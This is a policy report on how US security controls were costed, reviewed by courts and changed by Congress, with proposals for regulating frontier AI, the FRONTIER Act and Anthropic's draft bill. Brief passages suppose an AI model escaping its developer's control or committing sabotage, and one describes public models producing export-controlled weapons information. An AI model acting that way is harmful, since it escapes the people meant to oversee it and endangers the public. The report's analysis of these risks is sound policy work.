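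| Encryption | Software and equipment | Codes that US agencies could not break | Arms export law, then emergency powers | Staff and paperwork, under $2 million | *Junger*: source code is protected speech | Bill backed by most of the House, never passed |
| Select agents | Pathogens and toxins | Bioterrorism | Bioterrorism Act | Full impact analysis, $16 million a year | One charge dismissed over a drafting error | Hearings after laboratory accidents |
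| CFIUS | Foreign investments | Hostile owners | Defense Production Act | Paperwork, $18.5 million a year | *Ralls*: right to see unclassified evidence | Compulsory reports and certifications |
| AI chips and weights | Chips, weights and rented computing power | China's military use of AI | ECRA | Paperwork only | None | None enacted |
| June 2026 order | Access to two AI models | Foreign military intelligence | ECRA | None published | None; a customer's lawsuit is unresolved | A letter and a hearing |
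| Pentagon designations | Purchases from Anthropic | Sabotage or failure during operations | Two supply-chain laws | None found | One designation struck down | Duty to report on milder measures |

Executive Order 12866 did not apply to the two actions against Anthropic. Officials carried out the other five controls at least partly through general rules, but the quality of the analysis varied widely.

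Seven cases can more easily disprove a simple explanation for this than establish one. The controls are all prominent, and prominent controls probably attract more lawsuits and hearings than obscure ones. The cases also overlap, since the same export regulations governed encryption, AI chips and the June order, and two cases concern the same company. Agencies may also have written classified analyses.

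### Three security rules with published cost estimates

Three rules from outside the seven cases better show what agencies can do. The Treasury, the Justice Department and BIS published them within nine weeks of each other, at the end of the Biden administration. All three are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

The Treasury's outbound investment rule of November 2024 bans some American investments in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, AI or quantum technology, and makes investors report others. To estimate the cost, the Treasury Department started with a commercial database that showed about 106 relevant deals a year. It tripled that number because the data were incomplete, then multiplied it by the time each deal would take:

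318 deals × (10 hours to understand the rule + 40 to check the deal + 50 to report it) = 31,800 hours  
31,800 hours × $290 ≈ $9.2 million a year

The low estimate of $4.2 million assumes cheaper labour and no extra checking. The department had only doubled the number of deals in its proposal, and it used a higher multiple after commenters objected. One commenter thought the cost was at least ten times higher, but the department rejected this for lack of supporting data.

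The estimate leaves out investors' lost profits, which the department considered too speculative to measure. The department also acknowledged that investors from other countries might replace the Americans, much as foreign availability weakens export controls. In that case, the Chinese company would still get its money but lose the advice and contacts that often come with an American investor.

The Justice Department's bulk-data rule of January 2025 restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as health records. GAO's *Department of Justice* (2025) reports an estimated cost of $459 million a year, which covers lost business, security measures and compliance work. The department expected the rule to affect about 4,500 firms, so the average cost is roughly $100,000 a year per firm.

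The Justice Department compared the rule's cost with the computing and data-processing industry's revenue of $176 billion, and the cost is about 0.3% of that. The comparison suggests the industry can afford the rule, but not that the rule is worth its cost. The department also declined to estimate indirect costs, and said the benefits would outweigh them even if it could estimate them. Its conclusion would therefore have been the same whatever the indirect costs were, so its cost estimate cannot have affected that conclusion.

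BIS's connected-vehicles rule, also from January 2025, keeps certain communications equipment and driving software out of American passenger cars if the makers have ties to China or Russia. BIS worried that those governments could collect data from the cars or take control of them remotely. According to GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), the rule costs $160 million to $250 million a year. BIS warned that the rule could make American carmakers less competitive abroad and disrupt their supply chains.

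Companies told BIS in public comments that it had badly underestimated the work of tracing their suppliers, and BIS raised its estimate of the initial work from 180–240 hours per company to 310–430. In response to comments, it also dropped the requirement to submit detailed lists of components and left heavier commercial vehicles for a later rule. Routine compliance work is only a small part of the rule's total cost. Even if all 215 companies that BIS thought the rule might affect spent the maximum of $48,400 a year on it, they would spend about $10 million, less than 7% of the lower estimate for the whole rule.

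These rules show that an agency can publish a useful cost estimate for a security measure without revealing secrets. The agencies used wage statistics, business databases and information from the companies affected. They had much less success estimating benefits. The Treasury and the Justice Department called national-security benefits difficult to quantify but expected them to exceed the costs. In its submission to GAO, BIS described the benefit as better protection and a lower chance of a catastrophic attack.

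### Why some rules received an analysis

Security agencies sometimes estimate the costs of their rules, as civilian health and agriculture agencies do and as CDC did for select agents. BIS did so for the connected-vehicles rule, which it published one day after the AI Diffusion Rule. For the AI Diffusion Rule, it had counted at most 1,200 hours of paperwork, so the same bureau, under the same President, was evidently able to do a fuller analysis in the same week. The Treasury's record shows a similar but smaller contrast. It claimed an exemption from White House review for its 2020 CFIUS regulations but sent the outbound investment rule to OIRA with a comparison of alternatives.

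Agencies can analyse costs more easily when they can identify the domestic organisations that bear them, but they do not always do so. CDC had a list of registered laboratories and BIS could count carmakers, and both agencies analysed the costs to these groups. BIS could identify Nvidia even more easily, yet it published no estimate of lost chip sales. The Treasury made an estimate even though it could not identify every affected investor.

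The legal procedure fits the evidence better, although a statutory duty to follow ordinary rulemaking does not account for all of it. The Treasury Department claimed the foreign affairs exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act for its outbound rule, but it still took public comments because the President's executive order on outbound investment required it to.

| Rule | Public comments before the final rule | Subject to OIRA review | What the agency estimated |
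|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1996 | No | Yes | Government staff and paperwork |
| Select agents, 2005 | Yes, on an interim version | Yes | Laboratories' compliance costs |
| Nuclear classification, 2018 | Yes | No, not "significant" | No dollar figure |
| CFIUS, 2020 | Yes | No | Paperwork |
| Outbound investment, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Compliance costs, with alternatives compared |
| Bulk data, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Compliance costs and lost business |
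| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | No | Yes | Paperwork |
| Connected vehicles, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Compliance and wider costs |
| H200 chips, 2026 | No | Yes | Paperwork |

The four rules with fuller analyses all went through both public comment and OIRA review. Either one alone was not enough to produce a fuller analysis. OIRA can ask for an estimate, and commenters can show where it is wrong.

Court review could explain much of the same pattern. ECRA protects the chip rules from claims that they are arbitrary, but people can usually bring such claims against the select agent rules and rules under the emergency powers law. An agency that expects to defend its reasoning in court has a stronger motive to write it down. Urgency might also matter, because officials in a hurry may skip both the comments and the economic work. But urgency cannot explain the Diffusion Rule, which gave companies four months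 to comply. Nine rules are too few to separate these causes. This report includes the three recent rules because they had fuller analyses, so they are not evidence of how common such analyses are.

*Homeland Security and Regulatory Analysis* (Belcore and Ellig 2008) is a better guide to that. It examined all 13 economically significant rules that the Department of Homeland Security completed between its creation and the end of 2007. Together these rules cost at least $4 billion a year. Belcore and Ellig, of the free-market Mercatus Center, scored the department's analysis of each rule from zero to five on six questions, including whether it defined the problem, compared alternatives and estimated costs.

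The analyses scored an average of 7.46 out of 30, and the best scored 15. Seven did not explain what underlying problem the rule would solve, and five discussed no alternatives. The analyses did best on costs, averaging 2.15 out of five. More expensive rules did not get better analyses. The scores are the researchers' judgements, but they rated the rules separately before agreeing on a result, and their initial scores never differed by more than one point on any question.

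Belcore and Ellig suggest several reasons for the low scores:

- The department had about ten economists working on regulation among more than 159,000 staff, while the Environmental Protection Agency had about 200 economists among 18,000.
- Congress often set short deadlines.
- Congress often dictated what a rule should contain, so officials saw little point in studying alternatives.

The results also give some support to the procedural explanation. Interim final rules averaged 0.43 out of five for explaining the underlying problem, compared with 1.17 for ordinary final rules.

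Regulatory analysis is also poor outside security. Belcore and Ellig cite earlier research in which the average analysis of an environmental rule covered only about 30 of 76 items on a checklist. That checklist differs from the one used for security rules, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the security analyses were even worse.

### Whether break-even analysis can reject a rule

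White House officials accepted early on that security rules would not meet the usual standard. Center for Effective Government's *Industry Costs Pitted Against Public Needs in Homeland Security Policy* reports that John Graham, the outgoing head of OIRA, expected "a more practical and 'soft' test" for them. The Center, a critic of OIRA, objected that the same administration was using strict economic tests to block health and environmental rules.

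Break-even analysis is the obvious candidate for a softer test, but critics object that it can justify almost anything. The three recent rules show why, using the highest cost estimate for each and two illustrative losses:

| Rule | Highest yearly cost | Required cut in annual probability if the loss is $10 billion | Required cut if the loss is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment | $9.2 million | 0.09 points | 0.0009 points |
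| Connected vehicles | $250 million | 2.5 points | 0.025 points |
| Bulk data | $459 million | 4.6 points | 0.046 points |

To be worthwhile, the bulk-data rule would have to prevent a $10 billion disaster about once every 22 years, but a $1 trillion disaster only once in about 2,200 years. Nobody could show that the rule would fail to meet the second standard, so an official who wants to approve a rule can justify it by assuming a larger loss.

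The method can still reject a policy if analysts fix the size of the loss in advance. In 2011 the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied it to the increase in American homeland security spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, set out to use the ordinary methods of risk analysis, which multiply the probability of an attack by its cost and by the share of the risk that security measures remove. They put the extra spending at $75 billion a year and assumed that it removed 45% of the risk. For attacks costing $100 million each, about what a car bomb in New York's Times Square might have done in 2010, the break-even point is:

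$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

The spending would have been worthwhile only if the country otherwise faced more than four such attacks every day. If each attack cost $200 billion, the threshold would still be about five every six years. Only a much larger disaster, such as a nuclear explosion in a city, would make the whole increase easy to justify.

According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011), officials focused on worst cases, neglected how unlikely they were, and added probabilities that they should have multiplied. For example, if an attack requires a terrorist to obtain a weapon and reach the target, and each step has a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing both is 1%, not 20%.

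A defender of the spending could answer that terrorism does damage beyond the direct losses, because fear changes how people travel and invest. They could also argue that governments may have to act because voters demand it. Mueller and Stewart (2011) respond in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* that voters have often accepted a restrained response, and that officials have a duty to tell the public how limited the risk is. This weakens the claim that officials had no choice, but it does not settle how to value fear.

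Researchers have tried to make the assumed loss less arbitrary. In a 2007 working paper, RAND, a research institute, combined break-even analysis with a computer model of terrorism losses and applied it to a rule on travel documents at land borders. Once analysts have estimated the expected annual losses, they can express the break-even point as the percentage of those losses that a rule must prevent. If a rule costs $459 million and expected losses are $2 billion a year, it has to prevent about 23% of them. Officials can judge that figure more easily than a tiny change in probability, although they still have to trust the model.

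Comparing alternatives is another check on the method, because overestimating the loss makes every option look better. A 2007 Homeland Security rule required port workers to carry a new identity credential, at a total cost of $1.257 billion. The department's analysis also described a $326 million version in which private facilities would check their own employees. Congress had ruled that version out, and it lacked two features of the credential. Belcore and Ellig point out that the department did not discuss the useful question of whether those two features were worth the extra money.

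Officials should also add up the risk reductions claimed for different rules. For a $10 billion loss, the three rules in the table would together have to cut the annual probability by about 7.2 percentage points to break even. If they all addressed the same event and its probability was only 5% a year, they could not all break even, although each would pass if assessed separately. The rules actually address partly different dangers, but an agency that assesses them one at a time will not notice how much they overlap.

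### What courts were willing to examine

Courts have intervened on speech and fair-process grounds, but speech claims have been less successful than is often assumed. A judge stopped *The Progressive* from printing its article, and the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law. *Junger* and *Bernstein* left no binding ruling against the encryption controls. Anthropic's California case is the clearest victory for speech, but it concerned punishment for public criticism, so it offers little guidance on when the government may restrict speech because the speech itself is dangerous.

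Claims about fair process have a better record, but winning one does not necessarily change the outcome. Ralls won its appeal but never built its wind farms, and a court rejected Suirui's similar claim over Jupiter Systems.

The exact wording of statutes has mattered at least as much. The exemption for informational material helped defeat the first ban on TikTok, and a wrong section number defeated the ricin charge against Gibbs. Differences in wording between the two supply-chain laws help explain why Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington. Congress can amend these laws, so the decisions restrict officials only while the current wording stands.

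Judges have almost always accepted the government's view of the danger. Judge Lin came closest to questioning it when she compared officials' stated fear of sabotage with their continued negotiations over a contract. But she was testing whether officials believed their own explanation, and did not decide how dangerous Claude was. A court can test officials' sincerity without expert knowledge of the technology, but only if the government's conduct leaves evidence of what they believed.

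The government has also often changed course before a higher court could rule. It dropped the *Progressive* case once the information was public and rewrote the encryption rules before the rehearing in *Bernstein*. President Trump reopened the U.S. Steel review while the companies' lawsuit was pending, and the Commerce Department lifted the June order a week after a customer sued. These changes had different causes, and most gave the companies or publishers what they wanted. But they left the legal questions open, so officials can try the same kind of control again.

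### When Congress widened or narrowed a power

Congress has often widened a power soon after a crisis. News of Soviet spying prompted it to strengthen the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the anthrax letters led to controls on possessing pathogens, and the dispute over Dubai Ports World led to stricter reviews of state-owned buyers. But Congress has also acted without a sudden crisis. It passed the 2018 laws on exports and foreign investment after years of growing concern about China, and it expanded the power over nuclear information in the 2013 defence bill because the Energy Secretary had asked it to.

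The cases give much weaker support to the idea that Congress narrows these powers when industry organises. The best example is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, but it left the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged. Software companies persuaded a majority of the House to sponsor their encryption bill, but it never came to a vote.

Industry has done better with the executive branch. The Clinton administration relaxed the encryption rules, and the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule and later allowed more chip sales to China, all without a new statute. An administration can grant relief faster than Congress can, but it can also reverse itself more easily, so companies that win this way get little lasting protection. The companies and researchers that found the select agent rules most burdensome had no comparable success, perhaps because much less money was at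 stake.

Conditions that Congress attaches to a power have worked best when someone could go to court over them. The Pentagon's incomplete letters to congressional committees counted against it in court because Anthropic sued. CDC's late reviews of the select agent list had no such consequence. No law required the Commerce Department to answer the four House members who questioned the June order.

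## What the precedents imply for a federal rule on frontier AI

As of December 2026, no federal law requires developers to let anyone test a frontier model before release. Officials rely on a voluntary review, and developers know that the Commerce Department could send another export letter like the one Anthropic received in June. Several bills in Congress would give the government clearer power to block a dangerous model.

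### Federal policy in December 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the benchmarking process is classified, so developers have to ask the government whether their models qualify. The signed order expressly states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

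Semafor reported that the White House discussed a testing framework with OpenAI and Anthropic in August but did not plan to publish the details. Critics objected that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret. Semafor's columnist replied that the government was only getting a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it has good reason to keep private, and was not certifying models as safe. That defence would be stronger if the tests only informed officials, but OpenAI had already held back GPT-5.6 until the administration cleared it.

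According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The largest developers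 would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. An emergency order could suspend a model if the Commerce Secretary found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and lawmakers have put forward two stronger proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and three House members have circulated a draft SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden many of them. Passage is uncertain. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November election.

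Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. It uses similar thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, but the Commerce Department could not block a model on its own. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to officials or evaluators. Evaluators would register with Commerce but would not need a licence. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026)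 reports that safety advocates thought the draft would make blocking harder, and that Anthropic promised to revise part of it.

| | June executive order | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking | No binding rule | Notice and comment | Commerce could not set safety standards |
| Weighing of costs | No binding rule to analyse | Evaluators compare each model's benefits and risks | Judge considers harm to the developer, users and public |
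| Who can block a model | Nobody, on paper | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge |
| Court review | No binding decision to review | After a final order, for arbitrariness | Before any order, without deference |

Neither bill uses the estimated cost of the regulation itself as its main economic test. The FRONTIER Act's rulemaking section does not require such an estimate, though Executive Order 12866 would for an expensive rule. The bill has evaluators check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This break-even test for a single model would be very hard to apply, because evaluators would have to value everything that hundreds of millions of people might do with the model.

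Anthropic's draft has the opposite imbalance. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge must consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. The objection is partly right. The judge would consider the harm from blocking only after finding an imminent catastrophe. But without an instruction to compare the two harms, the judge might give too much weight to the one the company can document.

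### Matching the older regimes to AI

"Frontier AI" covers several things that a government might want to control, and no older regime suits them all.

| What the government wants to control | Closest older regime | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Research findings | Restricted Data | Companies and foreign laboratories make the discoveries |
| Stored model weights | Select agent rules | A thief can copy weights without removing them |
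| Access to a hosted model | Export controls | Dangerous users may be Americans |
| Ownership of a developer | CFIUS | An American owner can also release a dangerous model |

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a proposal to classify sensitive AI research as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. Researchers could publish a restricted finding only after the government declassified it. The analogy is partly sound, because one algorithmic discovery might let many developers build a dangerous model more cheaply. But when the government made nuclear secrecy permanent in 1946, it had organised almost all American nuclear weapons research. Today AI expertise is mostly inside companies, and officials would need those companies' help to recognise a dangerous finding. Foreign laboratories could also make the same discovery and publish it.

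Secrecy could also slow work on safety. Access to Restricted Data requires a security clearance, which the government generally gives only to citizens, and many engineers at the leading laboratories come from abroad. If officials classified a method for training more capable models, they might also have to classify research on how such models fail. The voluntary review of cryptography papers in the early 1980s avoided some of these problems, but in a much smaller field.

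Weights are more like a stock of dangerous microbes. Few organisations hold the weights of the most capable closed models, and the government could register the holders, check their staff and inspect their security. It already does this for 230 organisations under the select agent rules, while BIS expected its 2024 reporting rule to affect about 15. Inventories can miss a tiny sample stolen from a laboratory, and they would be even less useful for weights, because a thief who copies them has the whole model at once and leaves the original in place. Inspectors would therefore have to examine network limits and access logs instead of counting copies.

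Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* recommends that AI laboratories adopt technology control plans, which research universities and defence companies already use to manage a similar risk. Under such a plan, a company screens staff, logs their use of internal models, restricts physical and digital access, and audits the results. These plans suit a workforce with many foreigners better than a ban based on nationality, but they do nothing about weights that a developer has already published.

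Export law fits some answers from hosted models but not most uses of them. The Law Reform Institute tested whether public models from four American developers would produce information that the State Department's rules on weapons exports would probably control. Every model did so for at least one category of weapon or military equipment, without any attempt to trick it. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the test does not show how useful the information is.

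According to the Just Security essay, the developer is probably the exporter of an answer that contains export-controlled information, and could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model. But the developer cannot reliably classify every answer or verify every user's nationality. Blocking all requests related to a controlled subject would stop engineers and students from doing ordinary work. The essay recommends setting stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and considering whether foreign models can supply the same information.

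Even a perfect export rule would not cover harm that starts inside the United States. An American who uses a model to design a pathogen or attack a hospital is not a foreign person, and a model could escape its developer's control without any foreign person being involved. CFIUS has the same limit, because it can review a Chinese investor's stake in an AI company but not the safety of a model made by a wholly American company. Its mitigation agreements are still a useful precedent for a safety law that sets conditions company by company.

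Foreign open-weight models limit what any American control can achieve. The model behind DeepSeek's R1 fell far below the 10²⁶ compute threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. That version let Commerce raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, although developers tend to need less computing power over time to reach a given level of ability. Anthropic's policy framework (2026) proposed a lower starting threshold of 10²⁵ and suggested that one based on capabilities might eventually make more sense.

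### Whether model weights are speech

If model weights are speech, a law that requires a licence to publish them might be a prior restraint. The decisions in *Bernstein* and *Junger* protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but neither case concerned weights.

Rozenshtein argues that the reasoning for treating source code as speech does not extend to weights, because even a skilled engineer cannot read them and has to run the model or analyse it with other software to learn what it does. Weights are not speech merely because they convey information about themselves, since every object does that. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which handing over a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but this does not make the padlock speech. Scientific data is also unreadable in raw form, yet may have constitutional protection. Rozenshtein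 distinguishes weights from such data on the ground that people use weights mainly to make a computer perform a task, not to describe the world.

He allows two exceptions. First, controls on weights could violate users' rights if they stopped people from using models at all, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. Most people, however, use hosted models and do not need the weights. Second, the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against regulation. A court could still uphold the controls if they served an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and restricted no more speech than necessary.

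Other scholars reach a similar result by considering what models produce. Salib (2024) argues that a model's answer is not its developer's speech, because the developer did not conceive or endorse it. Salib also argues that it is not the user's speech, just as another person's answer to the user's question would not be. Salib accepts that the First Amendment still applies, though less strictly, when the government regulates tools that people use to speak. An essay on the legal site Lawfare adds that a limit on transmitting model weights regulates the dangerous things the weights can do, and that courts have upheld this kind of restriction even for source code.

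A different essay on Lawfare argues the opposing case, that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". A court would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the narrowest effective means. The essay concedes that this is contestable. In its favour, researchers do learn how models work by analysing weights with software, and some may need the weights to publish and check their findings. But this is a better argument for a research exception than for a right to distribute every model.

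The argument against a general right is stronger, at least when a rule targets a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. A rule that blocked a model because officials disliked its political answers would be much more likely to be struck down, whatever the legal status of the weights. Until a higher court decides, Congress cannot be sure which test a licensing law would have to pass.

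*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) therefore proposes that Congress build speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to stop a film, and get a prompt ruling from a judge. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion faulted the encryption rules for lacking such protections.

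By that standard, Anthropic's draft is safer than the July FRONTIER Act, because the government would have to go to court before it could block a model. If weights are not speech, this requirement would slow the government unnecessarily. The delay may still be worth accepting, since a court that found the law unconstitutional could leave the government without any licensing power.

Research papers have a much better claim to protection than weights. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system with fixed procedures, but they call an order that forbids publication of a particular finding a "classic" prior restraint, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The injunction against *The Progressive* is the obvious precedent for such an order, but no higher court reviewed it. A claim that a paper might help somebody build a dangerous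 model years later would be even harder to defend.

### A new statute or tighter export controls

Mark and Scher conclude that the government would need a new statute both to license models and to classify research. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are unlikely to find such broad powers in an old law. The statute could let an agency control training, the release of weights and access to hosted models separately. They compare this approach with existing licences for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. A reactor's builder, for example, needs a permit to construct it and a separate licence to operate it, and must include features that prevent accidents. The equivalent safeguards for AI might be keeping a model off outside networks and making its weights hard to steal.

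Supporters of classifying AI research take the Atomic Energy Act as their model. They point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that there are no widely reported cases of a terrorist group obtaining one. They acknowledge that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly to this record. Control over plutonium and enriched uranium probably explains more of it. Advanced chips play a similar role in AI, but companies have already sold them around the world.

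The Atomic Energy Act is a good precedent for explicit authority from Congress but a weaker one for effective secrecy, since the government lost control of the hydrogen bomb article within months. Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the project's page at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the analysis as a starting point on a subject outside the supervising team's expertise.

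Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, also favour domestic regulation, but they base their case on the failures of export controls. They accept that a hostile government could gain a real advantage from a model like Mythos if its safeguards failed, but they argue that three years of chip controls gave China a reason to develop cheaper models and publish them. By their figures, in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, and in 2026 they accounted for about 61% of use among its top models.

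Those figures show that customers have alternatives, but OpenRouter is only one service, and many businesses buy access directly from American developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser also treat the release of a Chinese model the day after the June order as a response to it. The order may have affected the marketing, but the developer must have trained the model before the order.

A ban on foreigners would hurt American laboratories, but the claim that it would shut out most of their engineers is overstated. That claim is based on a report that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. Export rules do not treat citizens and permanent residents as foreign persons, so the share shut out must be lower. It could still include people whom a laboratory cannot easily replace.

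China's own rules weaken the claim that American regulation would simply let China win. China requires a security assessment and a government filing before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. This is good evidence that a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving industry. It is weaker evidence about safety, because Chinese officials also use the process to control political content. American regulation would not remove foreign open-weight models from the internet, but it would reduce the danger from American models without cutting off allies, which an export ban cannot do.

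### Speed and secrecy, or a tested record

The best argument for national-security powers is that some dangers require action before a rule can be made. If testers discover that a publicly available model can help people shut down a power grid, officials need to act that day. They may also have evidence they cannot publish. Attackers could learn what to ask from an exact description of the test, and developers could use it to train their models to pass without making them safer. Publishing intelligence about a foreign group's plans might expose the source.

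This justifies a temporary order on a particular model better than a permanent rule for the whole industry. The general reasons for testing models before release are already public, and officials can publish companies' duties while keeping the most sensitive test questions secret. Judges can also read classified evidence in private, as the law on supply-chain exclusions allows.

Ordinary rulemaking gives officials a better chance to find mistakes. Companies know how long tests take and how their models work, and outside researchers can challenge what the companies claim. Comments of this kind improved both the select agent rules and the connected-vehicles rule. AI developers will also use the comment period to protect their interests, but they can lobby over a secret rule too, and nobody could then answer them in public.

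An ordinary rule is also harder to abandon, because an agency has to publish its reasons for repealing it, and a court can reject them. BIS, by contrast, abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule within months and loosened its policy on chip sales to China just as easily. An administration might still decline to enforce an ordinary rule, as President Trump did with the TikTok law. But companies would have more reason to invest in compliance if they expected the rule to survive the next change of policy.

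Agency procedure takes time, and Mark and Scher themselves worry that it may be too slow for AI. The July FRONTIER Act gave Commerce 180 days to issue its main rules through notice and comment. If OIRA took its usual two and a half months to review the proposal, and the same again for the final rule, about 30 days would remain for drafting, public comments and revisions. Commerce would probably miss the deadline or look for an exemption. It would also have to build a new office first, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does too little to establish that office.

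### One testing rule by several routes

Suppose the government wants federal testers to have 30 days with every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and wants to stop the release of any model that fails. Developers release 20 such models a year. Each test costs $2 million, and each month of delay costs the developer and its customers $50 million:

Testing: 20 × $2 million = $40 million  
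Delay: 20 × $50 million = $1 billion  
Total: $1.04 billion a year

These figures are invented, but they illustrate what an impact analysis could show. To break even by preventing a $100 billion catastrophe, the rule would have to cut its annual probability by 1.04 percentage points. If the rule prevented only incidents that did $1 billion in damage, the bill's threshold for property loss, even preventing one every year would not cover its cost. The result depends mostly on the delay. If federal testers could work during the developer's own final month of checks, the cost would fall to $40 million, and the required reduction would fall to 0.04 points for a $100 billion catastrophe and 4 points for a $1 billion incident.

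| Route | Published analysis | Hearing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule under a new statute | Full impact analysis, reviewed by OIRA | Public comments before the rule takes effect | Lawsuit claiming that the rule is arbitrary |
| Export rule under ECRA | Paperwork estimate, on past practice | Comments after it takes effect | Only constitutional claims or claims that BIS exceeded the law |
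| Is-informed letters | None | None required | The same narrow claims |
| Secrecy law like the Atomic Energy Act | None, on past practice | Before a judge, if the government seeks an injunction | Higher courts, with some evidence secret |
| Condition in a CFIUS agreement | None | Private negotiation | Fair procedure, but not the President's findings |

Under ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, Commerce would publish the $1.04 billion estimate with its proposal, developers could explain how much of the testing might overlap with their own, and Commerce would have to respond. But the ten-for-one order exempts a binding security rule only if officials have good cause to skip notice and comment. An agency that consulted the public first would probably have to find ten existing regulations to repeal, which gives officials a reason, though a poor one, to skip public comment.

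Under the export route, BIS could require a licence to offer the model to foreign persons and grant it only after the test. If BIS estimated the paperwork as it did for the Diffusion Rule, it would publish a burden of 30 hours a year, based on 20 applications at an hour and a half each. The rule could take effect at once, but it would depend on the doubtful theory that access to a hosted model is an export, and a developer could avoid the rule by serving only Americans and permanent residents. BIS could also send each developer the same requirement by letter, without a paperwork estimate.

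A secrecy law would work better for controlling a model's test results than for controlling its release. The government could classify a dangerous answer that testers obtained, but it would need a separate power to stop a company from offering the model. CFIUS could impose testing only where a foreign investment gave it jurisdiction, so two equally dangerous models could face different rules depending on who had invested in their developers.

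If a model was already public when testers found the danger, officials would need an emergency power instead. The July FRONTIER Act allowed a provisional order of up to 45 days. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within another 30 days. At that hearing the government would have to share all the information it relied on, which goes further than the right Ralls won to see unclassified evidence. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

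These terms would have improved on the June letter to Anthropic in almost every respect except access to a court. Until a final order replaced a provisional one, judges could hear only claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. An 18-day shutdown like the one in June could therefore begin and end without review. If officials used a provisional order to punish a company for criticising them, the company might have to wait for a final order before it could argue this in court.

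The bill would also have made its emergency procedure the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, so officials could try to avoid the new procedure by citing it again. Congress could close both gaps with a rule that covers any order suspending public access to a model on security grounds and lets a judge review the order within days while it stays in force.
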